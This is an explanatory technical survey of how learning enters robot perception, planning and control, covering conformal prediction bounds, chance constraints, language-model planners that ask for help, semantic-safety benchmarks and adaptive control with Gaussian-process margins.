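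The design also lets losses add up, because the software compares each candidate only with the current predictor, which may already be worse than the original. A hundred accepted updates that each used the full 0.15% allowance would produce a total loss of about 15%. Comparing every candidate with the original as well would prevent this.

### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

This kind of check is only as good as its measure of error. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) objects that standard evaluations count all errors equally, regardless of how much each one matters for safe driving. For example, if a test contains 10,000 people and a detector misses only the 100 who are too close for a late reaction, it still scores 99%.

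*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports detection separately for pedestrians who are less than 20 metres away and less than 1.7 seconds from a collision. Training that gave more weight to critical pedestrians raised two detectors' detection rates for this group by 2.5% and 3.2%, while performance elsewhere stayed stable. An adapting robot needs its detection rate for critical cases measured separately after every update.

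An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. The 2024 US roadmap rejects a car that misses a person 1% of the time, but a designer might reply that a camera gets many chances to detect each person. Suppose the trolley's detector misses a person in 1% of frames and takes ten frames a second. If the errors are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01^5, or 10^-10. With a person always in view, such a run would happen on average about once in 32 years.

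However, whatever caused the first miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector always misses people in dark coats under a broken lamp, and they account for 1% of the frames with a person in them. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the probability of five misses in a row is also about 1%, which is 100 million times higher than if misses were independent. In less extreme cases, where each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is about 0.7%. Five misses last half a second, in which a trolley moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre.

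Evidence from real detectors suggests that misses can persist across frames. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by cause and found the well-known difficulty with small and partly hidden people, who generally stay that way for several frames. Motro and Ghosh describe a car that a lidar detector missed for three consecutive frames, probably because it was distant and black surfaces absorb laser light. Tracking software that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would have cut its estimated probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%, while software that allowed for persistent misses would have cut it only to 87.5%.

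Better tracking helps only after the detector has found the person at least once. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the robot needs a redundant source of sensor data to catch someone the detector never finds. The second sensor should also fail for different reasons, but a camera and a lidar may both have difficulty detecting a dark coat at dusk. Safety-rated sensors, covered in later sections, offer a check that does not depend on the learned detector.

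### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A robot could also slow down when its surroundings look unlike its training data. Software usually detects this by converting an image into a list of numbers that describe its content, then raising an alarm if the distance between that list and those of familiar images exceeds a threshold.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proposes raising an alarm only when the image is unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also uncertain, because an unfamiliar image does not always lead to failure. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but no alarm is raised when the policy acts confidently in an unfamiliar scene.

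The opposite error is harder to fix. The person in the dark coat takes up a small part of an otherwise ordinary warehouse image, so the image as a whole may look familiar. Slow changes can also go undetected. One of Antonazzi and colleagues' signals compares each image with a running memory that draws 1% of its content from each new frame. At ten frames a second, half of that memory is less than seven seconds old, so it can adapt to a gradual sunset without the signal registering a change. They add a second signal that measures how far current images have moved from the data behind the active add-ons.

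### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets such thresholds, and also safety margins, from a sample of past errors, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. Suppose engineers measure the error in a trolley detector's estimate of the distance to a person on 99 separate occasions. If they accept a bound that fails 5% of the time, they take the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 metres, the trolley should keep 0.8 metres from a person's estimated position to stay half a metre from the real one.

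The proof is a matter of counting. The next error brings the total to 100. If all 100 arise in the same way, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. For n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the rank to use is:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a 5% target, so k is 19 and the threshold is the largest score of all. With 18 runs, the formula would still ask for the 19th smallest, and there would be no finite bound.

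The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Ninety-nine consecutive frames of one person violate this condition because their errors resemble each other more than they resemble errors for the next person. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings also undermine the guarantee.

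Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that it applies across many possible calibration samples and may not hold exactly for the one the engineers collected. With 99 independent errors, the true rate for a given sample typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. The 95% is also an average over situations, so the 5% of failures could all involve people in dark coats. A bound on distance errors also doesn't cover people the detector misses, because they have no estimated distance.

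When engineers use the method to set an alarm, the guarantee usually concerns false alarms. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits how often the alarm sounds during successful runs in familiar conditions, and relies on experiments for everything else. Even an alarm that never sounds would meet that limit. Engineers can instead bound missed failures, according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), but this requires examples of unsafe behaviour, which are hard to collect near people.

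### What happens when the network changes

Adaptation breaks exchangeability because the 99 errors came from the old network and the next error will come from a new one. The next error can no longer be assumed equally likely to hold any rank. The old bound will be too cautious if the new network is more accurate, but it may fail much more often than 5% of the time if the new network has begun to collapse.

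One solution is to adapt in batches, freeze the result and measure its errors again before relying on it. *Juno* (2026) shows that adaptation can work in batches, although it changes the whole policy, not just perception. In each new condition, a robot arm made 40 attempts at its tasks, the software retrained the policy offline, and the researchers tested the frozen result. Success rose from 40% to 65% with artificial noise in the images, and from 55% to 70% under changing lights. But a policy that succeeds 40% of the time would be expected to fail about 24 of its 40 data-gathering attempts, so somebody has to make those failures harmless.

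If the network has to keep changing, engineers can adjust the bound as the robot works. Adaptive conformal prediction replaces the fixed rate α with a setting α(t), which changes after each prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and γ controls how fast the setting adjusts. If α is 0.05 and γ is 0.01, a failure lowers the setting by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and a success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next bound slightly. One failure offsets 19 successes, so the setting stays level only if one prediction in 20 fails.

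The method works without exchangeability. If the setting falls too low, the bound becomes infinite and cannot fail, and if it rises too high, the bound becomes empty and always fails, so the setting can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the changes over T predictions shows that the average failure rate differs from α by the net change in the setting divided by γT. With these values, the failure rate after 10,000 predictions must be within about one percentage point of 5%, however the network has changed.

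That figure describes the long run and doesn't give a probability for the next decision. Around 500 of the 10,000 predictions may fail, and the failures may come in clusters. If the trolley enters a dark corridor and the bound fails five times in a row, the setting falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. Ninety-nine past errors are too few to give a finite bound at that level, so the trolley has to stop, but it may already have travelled a metre by then.

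The update also requires the true answer after each prediction. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) points out that the true errors in a robot's model of its own motion, which it needs to bound, are not directly available. Perception has the same problem. A trolley may be able to measure someone's true distance as it gets closer, but if it never detects the person, the software cannot record the failure.

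*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm for classifiers that adapt during deployment. The alarm needs no new labels because it estimates the classifier's errors from its uncertainty. Suppose the classifier was uncertain but correct on 4% of labelled images collected beforehand. If it is now uncertain about 20% of images, and the share of uncertain but correct answers has not grown, it must be getting at least about 16% wrong. The alarm sounds when this estimate, after allowing for statistical error, exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Under the method's assumptions, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however long the classifier runs.

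Schirmer and colleagues report that the alarm reliably detects harmful changes across a range of datasets and adaptation methods. It fails when a network becomes confident in its mistakes, because the estimated error then falls. It also responds slowly, because it tracks the average error since the start of service. If a network gets 5% of its first 10,000 images wrong and then 30% of the rest, the overall average takes another 2,500 images to reach 10%. At ten images a second, the trolley would drive for more than four minutes with the worse network before an alarm set at 10% could sound.

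## How does learning enter planning, and what keeps the plans safe?

After perception software has located the people and objects around a robot, a planner decides what to do next. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, scores each sequence on criteria such as the time it takes, and picks the best-scoring one that satisfies the safety constraints. The result might be a path for a delivery trolley or a list of steps for a kitchen robot. Learning can change the planner's predictions, its scoring and the steps it evaluates, so a plan can be dangerous even when perception is perfect.

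### How risk accumulates over a plan

No prediction about a person or a wet floor is certain. Engineers therefore often replace an absolute safety constraint with a chance constraint, which limits the probability of breaking it:

P(violation) ≤ δ.

The designer chooses δ and must also state the period it covers. If the limit is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps can reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A trolley that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

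Real steps are rarely independent. If a single wrong estimate of the floor's grip caused all the violations, they would occur together, and the chance of having any could be as low as 0.1%. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can divide the total allowed risk δ equally among the T steps, giving each δ/T. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual probabilities, so it stays within δ. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps within 5%, the planner can accept only 0.005% at each step, so it usually has to leave wide margins.

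### Predicting how people will move

A trolley needs to estimate where people will be in a few seconds, because it can't stop at once. A simple predictor assumes that everyone will keep walking at their current speed and in their current direction. A learned predictor uses the last second or two of a person's movement and the layout of the room to assign a probability to each place the person might go. It can learn from recorded walks that people slow down at doorways or turn towards the coffee machine. It can also keep learning in service without anyone labelling data, since the robot's sensors record where the person went.

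Training data for close encounters between robots and people are scarce. *Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a research roadmap by robotics academics, attributes this to the variety of human behaviour, the need for stronger safety guarantees and ethical limits on recording people. The roadmap also calls for robots to predict behaviour without profiling people on the basis of bias. This requirement restricts which features a predictor may use, even if they improve its average accuracy.

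A harder problem is that people react to the robot. Recorded walks show only how people moved around the robot under its old policy, or with no robot present. In the notation used earlier, a pedestrian's movement is part of the disturbance w, which now depends on the policy π. If the trolley and a pedestrian move to the same side to avoid each other, both predictions were reasonable but wrong. In a crowded corridor, a predictor that doesn't account for people making room may predict that every route is blocked, and the trolley will stand still.

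Learning from people's reactions can make a planner dangerously reliant on people getting out of the way. Suppose people stepped aside in 98 of the trolley's last 100 encounters. A model trained on those encounters will predict that the next person will step aside too, so the planner keeps the trolley on course. Over 200 encounters in a day, the trolley would keep heading towards about four people who don't move. Others may learn to jump clear, and each jump adds evidence to the training data that holding course is safe.

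Conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one, doesn't solve this. A bound calibrated on people's responses to a slow trolley may fail for a fast one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) lists further drawbacks of earlier planners that used such bounds. Some guarantees held only on average over a plan, some were too conservative because they divided the risk among the steps, and others needed extra calibration data.

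A designer can instead make the predictor depend on the robot's own plan, so that it estimates how people would respond to each candidate path. This requires data on how people respond to different paths, including bad ones. A cruder method, which needs no learned prediction, is for the trolley to keep enough clearance to stop even if someone walks straight at it at 2 metres per second. If the trolley is also moving at 2 metres per second, it needs two seconds and 2 metres to stop, during which the person covers 4 metres. With the half-metre limit added, the required clearance is 6.5 metres. At half a metre per second, the trolley needs only about 1.6 metres, so it can work near people if it moves slowly.

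### Learning costs from corrections

A planner's costs determine how it trades one aim against another, and the right trade-off often depends on the user. Engineers can write the cost of a plan as w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures a feature of the plan, such as its duration or its closeness to people, and each weight w sets how much that feature matters. (These weights are separate from the disturbance w.) Inferring the weights from examples of good behaviour is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which software works out what an expert was trying to achieve. People can also say which of two behaviours they prefer, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how such comparisons train a model of what people want.

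A physical correction supplies similar evidence. If a worker pushes the trolley onto a wider path around a desk, the software can assume that the new path should have cost less than the old one, and adjust every weight:

w(new) = w(old) − η(φ(corrected) − φ(original)).

The number η sets how much a correction changes the weights. Suppose the correction lowers a measure of closeness from 0.8 to 0.3 and lengthens the trip from 10 to 12 seconds. With both weights at 1 and η at 0.1, the weight on closeness rises to 1.05 and the weight on time falls to 0.8. The trolley will now take wider paths everywhere, although the worker may only have wanted to protect a cup of coffee on that desk.

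Such errors are tolerable while they affect only comfort or speed. But any term in the cost function can be outweighed by other terms, so if the half-metre limit were one of them, several impatient users could teach the trolley to pass close to people. The limit therefore belongs in the safety constraint g, where corrections can't change it.

### Planning in a learned world model

Comparing plans also requires predicting what each action would do. A world model is a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after an action, so the planner can evaluate the predicted results of many actions before the robot performs one. This is useful for soft things such as rope and cloth. But a planner searching for the best-scoring plan may choose one that scores well only because the model's predictions are wrong.

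*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that allows for these errors. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a few numbers, 12 for the rope task. These numbers and their changes since the previous image form the state. A second network predicts the next state from the current one and the chosen action, and a third gives each predicted state a score for whether it breaks the safety constraint. Nath and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the prediction errors and to make the third network's threshold stricter.

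The planner then computes a tube around its planned path. The tube contains every state the robot could reach if the prediction errors stay within their bounds and a feedback controller keeps correcting the motion. The planner accepts a path only if the whole tube avoids the states scored as unsafe. It gives each step of a T-step plan a failure allowance of δ/T. By the theorem, the true compressed state then stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ.

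The proof assumes that the error at each step is exchangeable with the calibration errors, that the planner's error bounds contain the calibrated ones along the path the robot actually takes, and that the controller can handle every error within them. The calibration data came from the same expert runs as the training data, but a safety constraint can push the robot away from what the experts did. In a cube-moving task, for example, the trained model tended to lift the cube high, but the constraint required the gripper to stay below 9 centimetres. To limit this mismatch, Nath and colleagues confine the tube to a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. The theorem also doesn't cover errors in the network that recognises unsafe states. If that network scores a collision as safe, the robot can stay inside the tube and still collide.

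They tested the method in simulation, with 35 start and goal combinations for each task. The table compares it with a planner that had the same safety constraint but no margins for prediction error, and with one with no safety constraint.

| Task and constraint | Safe with full method | Safe without error margins | Safe without constraint | Safe and reached goal with full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
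| Two-joint arm, forbidden range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% | 94.3% |
| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% | 54.3% | 88.6% |

The margins for error were clearly decisive in the cube and rope tasks. A competing method, which replaced actions whose learned safety score was unacceptable, was safe in every run with the two-joint arm but in none with the cube. Still, after 35 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

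The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope, so the theorem guarantees at best a 60% chance that the rope stays in its tube over a ten-step plan. Ten steps last half a second at the 20 steps per second of their recorded rope data. The planner also took 0.65 seconds to compute each rope step, but this didn't matter in simulation, which paused until the step was ready. On real hardware, two arms stretched a rope to match a goal image, but that planner ran without the safety constraints.

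If a robot retrains its world model in service, engineers must recalibrate the error bounds. They also need images of unsafe states to train the network that recognises those states. Nath and colleagues got these images from a simulator, but collecting them with a real trolley could injure people.

### Language models that choose the steps

Joint angles and tubes are too detailed for planning a task such as clearing a kitchen, so developers increasingly use a large language model, often one that also takes images, to choose the steps. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement. Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. With 300 independent decisions per task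 and a 0.1% error rate for each, about a quarter of tasks would contain at least one error.

Instructions to the language model can limit its choices. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the model must look at the scene first and default to a conventional motion planner for picking up and placing rigid objects. It may use a vision-language-action model after repeated failures or for soft objects, and must look again before marking a task as finished. These rules make plans more predictable but don't prove them correct. Billard and colleagues point out that checking whether a language model's plan is logical and feasible remains a challenge, whereas older logic-based planners do this well.

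### Planners that ask for help

Language models can be confident and wrong, and people's instructions are often ambiguous. Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, was an early attempt to make a robot that plans with a language model ask for help at the right time. The language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model scores each one. Conformal prediction sets a threshold using scenarios in which people have marked the right answer. If only one option scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out. If both bowls do, it asks which one the person meant.

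The threshold keeps the right option in a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85%. In a plan with several steps, each action changes what the robot faces next, so Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one example and calibrate on the lowest score that any correct step received. The guarantee then covers the entire sequence. They used 400 calibration examples, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps.

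In one test, a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can perform whatever step it chooses, that the text description of the scene is complete and that people answer correctly. It also counts all failures equally, so the permitted 15% could include putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

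A robot that asks too often is tiresome, and a higher success target makes it ask more. To reduce the asking, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to leave fewer options above the threshold while keeping the guarantee.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address the assumption that the robot can do what it plans. Their software takes several possible movements from the robot's policy, uses a world model to predict the result of each, and has a vision-language model describe the results. The vision-language model then picks the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the block should go on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and show it what to do.

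The software learns from these demonstrations by training a correction to the original policy's actions, leaving the large policy itself unchanged. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's confidence. Answering a question takes less effort than giving a demonstration, so separating cases that need only an answer from those that need a demonstration saves people work. However, each correction changes the movements that the policy proposes, so this guarantee also needs recalibration.

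### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can be certain of what its user wants, do it precisely and still cause harm. Suppose a kitchen robot puts a hot pan on a plastic chair. It touches nobody, moves slowly and keeps every required distance, so the function g indicates no violation while the chair melts. Sermanet and colleagues use the term semantic safety for such common-sense limits. Their examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Designers can't list all these limits in advance, and many depend on context. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but not for one clearing a dining table.

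Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise these hazards. They started from hospital injury reports and photographs of homes and offices, then used AI models to add dangers to the images and write accompanying instructions. The model being tested must say whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of answers that match people's judgements (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). The best result was 84.3%, so the model disagreed with people in about one case in six.

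That result came from adding a "constitution", a list of written safety rules, to the model's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues generated the rules from the same kinds of data, and automatically rewriting one constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. People can easily read and change rules written in plain language. But if a few new sentences can alter so many judgements, an edit to a deployed robot's rules needs testing just as a new policy does.

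A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tests more than yes-or-no judgements. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, collected 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. In the written scenarios, the leading models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the danger, with the top models scoring 74%. Models also recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with gaps of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

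For each video, Jindal and colleagues asked when a robot could last have intervened to prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. If a robot acted that much too late, the trolley would travel another 1.5 metres.

Models had to point to objects in the images that the robot could handle safely, within limits such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. They broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models had their highest violation rate on limits set by the gripper's shape and type, so a planner may ignore an updated description of a gripper that has been replaced or damaged in service. More time to reason reduced the errors, as did further training on examples of reasoning about such limits. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores show only how models performed in 2025.

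Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards rather than relying on a model's judgement alone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If two safeguards each miss 10% of hazards independently, together they miss only 1%. But a collision-avoidance system cannot detect that a chair is made of plastic, so for the hot pan, almost all the protection has to come from the semantic layer.

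The company's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and tests models that direct other robot software. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. Her announcement gives no scores. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on earlier tests of following safety instructions and detecting people. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

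*LEASH* (2026) introduces another test, RoboRisk, with 92 tasks for planners based on language models. One group of tasks takes place in a kitchen with a knife, a lit candle, an open microwave and a person. A planner that asks for permission always gets the same reply, which tells it to proceed but adds no facts. The reply gives consent but doesn't show that the action is safe, since a user who says yes may not have noticed the candle. *LEASH* also proposes adding three checks to the planner that the user's permission cannot override.

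These tests still leave out much of what happens on a working robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that ASIMOV-Agentic covers decisions about load, reach and uncertainty but not faults that occur at a particular moment or disturbances while the robot is moving. Another benchmark, RT-Safe, lets events continue while the model computes its answer, but only in simulation. None of the benchmarks the paper reviews measures the full delay on a real robot, from the first sign of danger to the moment the robot stops.

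## How does learning enter control?

After a planner chooses a path, a controller turns it into motor commands, often a hundred or more times a second. The controller relies on a model of how the robot responds to those commands, or on a policy trained with one. A new load or a worn joint makes the model wrong. Engineers can re-estimate a few physical quantities while the robot works, learn the model's errors from data, or train a policy in advance to cope with many versions of the robot.

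### Re-estimating a physical quantity

Adaptive control adjusts a controller during operation to suit a system whose properties are uncertain or changing. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces it to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots for fast aircraft whose operating conditions varied too widely for fixed settings.

Suppose the software of a small wheeled robot estimates the robot's mass at 4 kg. By Newton's law, a = F/m, a push of 10 newtons (N) from the motors should accelerate the robot at 2.5 metres per second squared, but the sensors measure only 2.0. This measurement implies a mass of 10/2.0, or 5 kg, so the software raises its estimate to 5 kg. Perhaps somebody has put a 1 kg parcel on top. The change matters for safety because, with 10 N of braking force, the robot stops from 2 metres per second in 0.8 metres at 4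 kg but needs 1 metre at 5 kg.

Most adaptive controllers then act as if the estimate were exact, a principle called certainty equivalence. Sensor noise makes this risky. If the measured acceleration can be wrong by 0.1 m/s² in either direction, the 10 N push gives a mass estimate between 4.8 and 5.3 kg. A 1 N push accelerates the robot at only 0.2 m/s², so the same error gives an estimate between 3.3 and 10 kg.

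Combining many pushes reduces the effect of noise. A least-squares estimate gives more weight to strong pushes:

1/m = Σ F a / Σ F².

If the errors are independent and typically about 0.1, the mass estimate from a single 10 N push is typically off by 0.25 kg, and averaging 100 such pushes reduces the error to 0.025 kg. But averaging also slows the response to a real change. If the parcel arrived halfway through those 100 pushes, the estimate would be 4.4 kg, which is wrong for the mass both before and after it arrived. Engineers can speed up the response by giving old data less weight, but this makes the estimate noisier.

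More data do not help if they are all alike. Suppose the robot always pushes with 10 N and always accelerates at 2.0 m/s². A mass of 5 kg explains this, but so does a mass of 4 kg with 2 N of friction, because (10 − 2)/4 is also 2.0. A push of 15 N would distinguish the two cases, since it would produce 3.0 m/s² in the first and 3.25 m/s² in the second. Without that push, the software may infer friction when the real cause is the parcel. Because friction helps a robot brake, the software would then predict a stop in 0.67 metres when the robot needs 1 metre.

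The condition that rules out such ambiguity is persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines it as follows:

∫ Φ(τ) Φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α I, over every period from t to t + T.

The vector Φ holds the quantities that multiply the unknowns. In the example, these are the acceleration, which multiplies the mass, and the number 1, which multiplies the friction force. I is the identity matrix. The condition requires the data in every period of length T to vary in every direction by at least a fixed positive amount α. When the acceleration is always 2.0, the matrix on the left is T times [4, 2; 2, 1]. Its determinant is zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), persistent excitation is both necessary and sufficient for the estimates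 to converge to their true values.

A robot may have to vary its commands deliberately to meet this condition, which can interfere with its task. For example, a trolley carrying soup should not jerk back and forth to measure its mass. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Feldbaum with describing this conflict in 1960, under the name dual control. A good controller has to probe the system to learn about it, but also act cautiously because its knowledge is uncertain.

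### Following a path with the wrong estimate

Many adaptive controllers avoid the conflict because they do not need the true values. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how an ideal robot would respond to each command, and the software adjusts the controller's settings until the real robot responds the same way. The MIT rule, an early version from 1958, changed each setting in the direction that reduced the current error. It could become unstable if there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting.

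Later designs start from a stability proof. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain the method with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like a store of energy. With one error and one setting, it is:

U = P e² + (s − s*)²/Γ.

Here e is the difference between the real and the ideal motion, s is the current setting, s* is the unknown ideal setting, and P and Γ are positive numbers. Designers choose an update rule that makes U fall by an amount proportional to e² at each step, and s* cancels out of this rule. Since U cannot fall below zero, the error shrinks towards zero. But when e reaches zero, U stops falling, even if s is still far from s*.

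A robot can follow its path perfectly with the wrong settings. These settings are harmless as long as the robot repeats the same movements. They become dangerous if engineers calculate a mass from them and use it to compute a stopping distance, because good tracking is no evidence that the mass is right.

The proof also needs a matching assumption, which is that some setting would make the real robot behave like the ideal one. If the load is too heavy for the motors, no such setting exists. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that by the early 1980s researchers had found these designs inadequate against outside disturbances and dynamics missing from the model, such as an arm flexing.

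Engineers responded by restricting the adaptation. A dead zone ignores errors small enough to be noise. Leakage pulls each estimate steadily back towards a default value, and projection confines it to a fixed range, such as 4 to 10 kg. According to Vernade and colleagues, leakage and projection keep the estimates bounded but can leave a lasting error. The lasting error is often worth accepting for safety, since engineers can test the robot across the whole range before it enters service.

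Online adaptation of this kind can also support a trained policy. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) combines a learned walking policy with a model-based controller that adapts as the robot walks. When the real robot carried a 2.5 kg load, it gradually drifted left without adaptation and walked straighter with it.

### Learning the errors of a model

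Estimating a mass works only if the engineer has the right equation and lacks a few numbers. No simple equation describes how a wheel slips on wet leaves or how a cable drags on an arm. Engineers can keep their physics model and learn the remaining error from data, often with a Gaussian process. This method predicts the error in a new situation from errors in similar past ones, and states how uncertain each prediction is:

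μ(z) = q(z)ᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ r,

σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − q(z)ᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ q(z).

The new situation z consists of a state and a command. The list r holds the physics model's past errors, and Σ is the noise in their measurements. The engineer chooses the kernel κ, a formula for how closely the errors in two situations should be related. K contains the kernel's values for every pair of past situations, and q(z) contains its values for z paired with each past situation. The mean μ is added to the physics model's prediction, and the uncertainty band usually extends a few standard deviations σ on either side.

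Suppose, for example, that before collecting data the engineer expects typical acceleration errors of 0.2 and measurement noise of 0.1. On one ramp the robot then accelerates 0.3 less than the physics model predicted. For that ramp, the formulas give a correction of −0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.09. For a ramp half as closely related under the kernel, the correction is −0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.18. In a situation unlike any in the data, the correction is zero and the standard deviation stays at 0.2.

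If every assumption is right, a band of two standard deviations contains the true error at a given point about 95% of the time. But a moving robot passes through many points, and a guarantee must cover them all. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) therefore defines a bound that must hold everywhere in a region at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) reports that existing bounds of this kind were too conservative to be useful, so practitioners often replaced them with rules of thumb and lost the guarantee. The paper proposes tighter bounds and tests them on numerical examples.

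### Tightening constraints by the band

The band becomes useful for safety in model predictive control. This method repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state. In learning-based model predictive control, part of the model comes from data, and the controller leaves a margin for its uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that crosses hilly ground with a speed limit of 0.6 metres per second. The controller replaces the limit with a tighter one:

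|v| + βσ ≤ 0.6.

Here v is the predicted speed, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the width of the margin. If σ is 0.05 and β is 2, the controller may plan for at most 0.5 metres per second. With β at zero, the car exceeded the limit. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations, but the car performed its task less well. Training data from a stretch the car had not sampled before then narrowed the margin, and the car performed better while staying within the limit.

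The band grows with each step of the plan, because the error in one prediction carries over into the next. Many methods simplify the calculation by treating successive errors as independent. If each of ten steps adds an independent error of typically 0.01 metres per second, the total is about 0.03. But if the whole floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the errors all have the same sign and the total is 0.1. A controller that assumed independence would then have a margin about a third as wide as it should be.

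A worst-case version uses a fixed bound instead of a probability. If the small robot's mass is certain to be between 4 and 6 kg, the controller can plan every stop for 6 kg and allow 1.2 metres. This is safe for any mass in the range, but wasteful if the robot usually carries nothing.

### What makes the band wrong

A poorly chosen kernel makes the band too narrow. Schoellig and colleagues trained models of a bumpy road with a gap in the measurements. A model with the right repeating pattern built into its kernel predicted the missing stretch well. Models with the wrong pattern or poorly chosen kernel settings predicted the wrong road shape, with a narrow band around it. The same error could occur in a warehouse robot if its kernel were set for grip that changes slowly over tens of metres. The band would stay narrow across a small patch of oil where the robot had never driven.

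Learning the kernel's settings from data does not remove the problem, because misjudged settings can produce overconfident bounds, as *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) warns. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) points out that existing bounds rely on prior knowledge that many real tasks lack.

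Contact causes a different failure. Most common kernels are based on the assumption that similar situations have similar errors, but the forces on a gripper change abruptly when it touches a table. Suppose the table pushes back with 10 N for every millimetre the gripper presses into it. Two millimetres below the surface, the real force is 20 N, but a model trained only on movement through air predicts no force, and its uncertainty band is narrow because the training data are so close.

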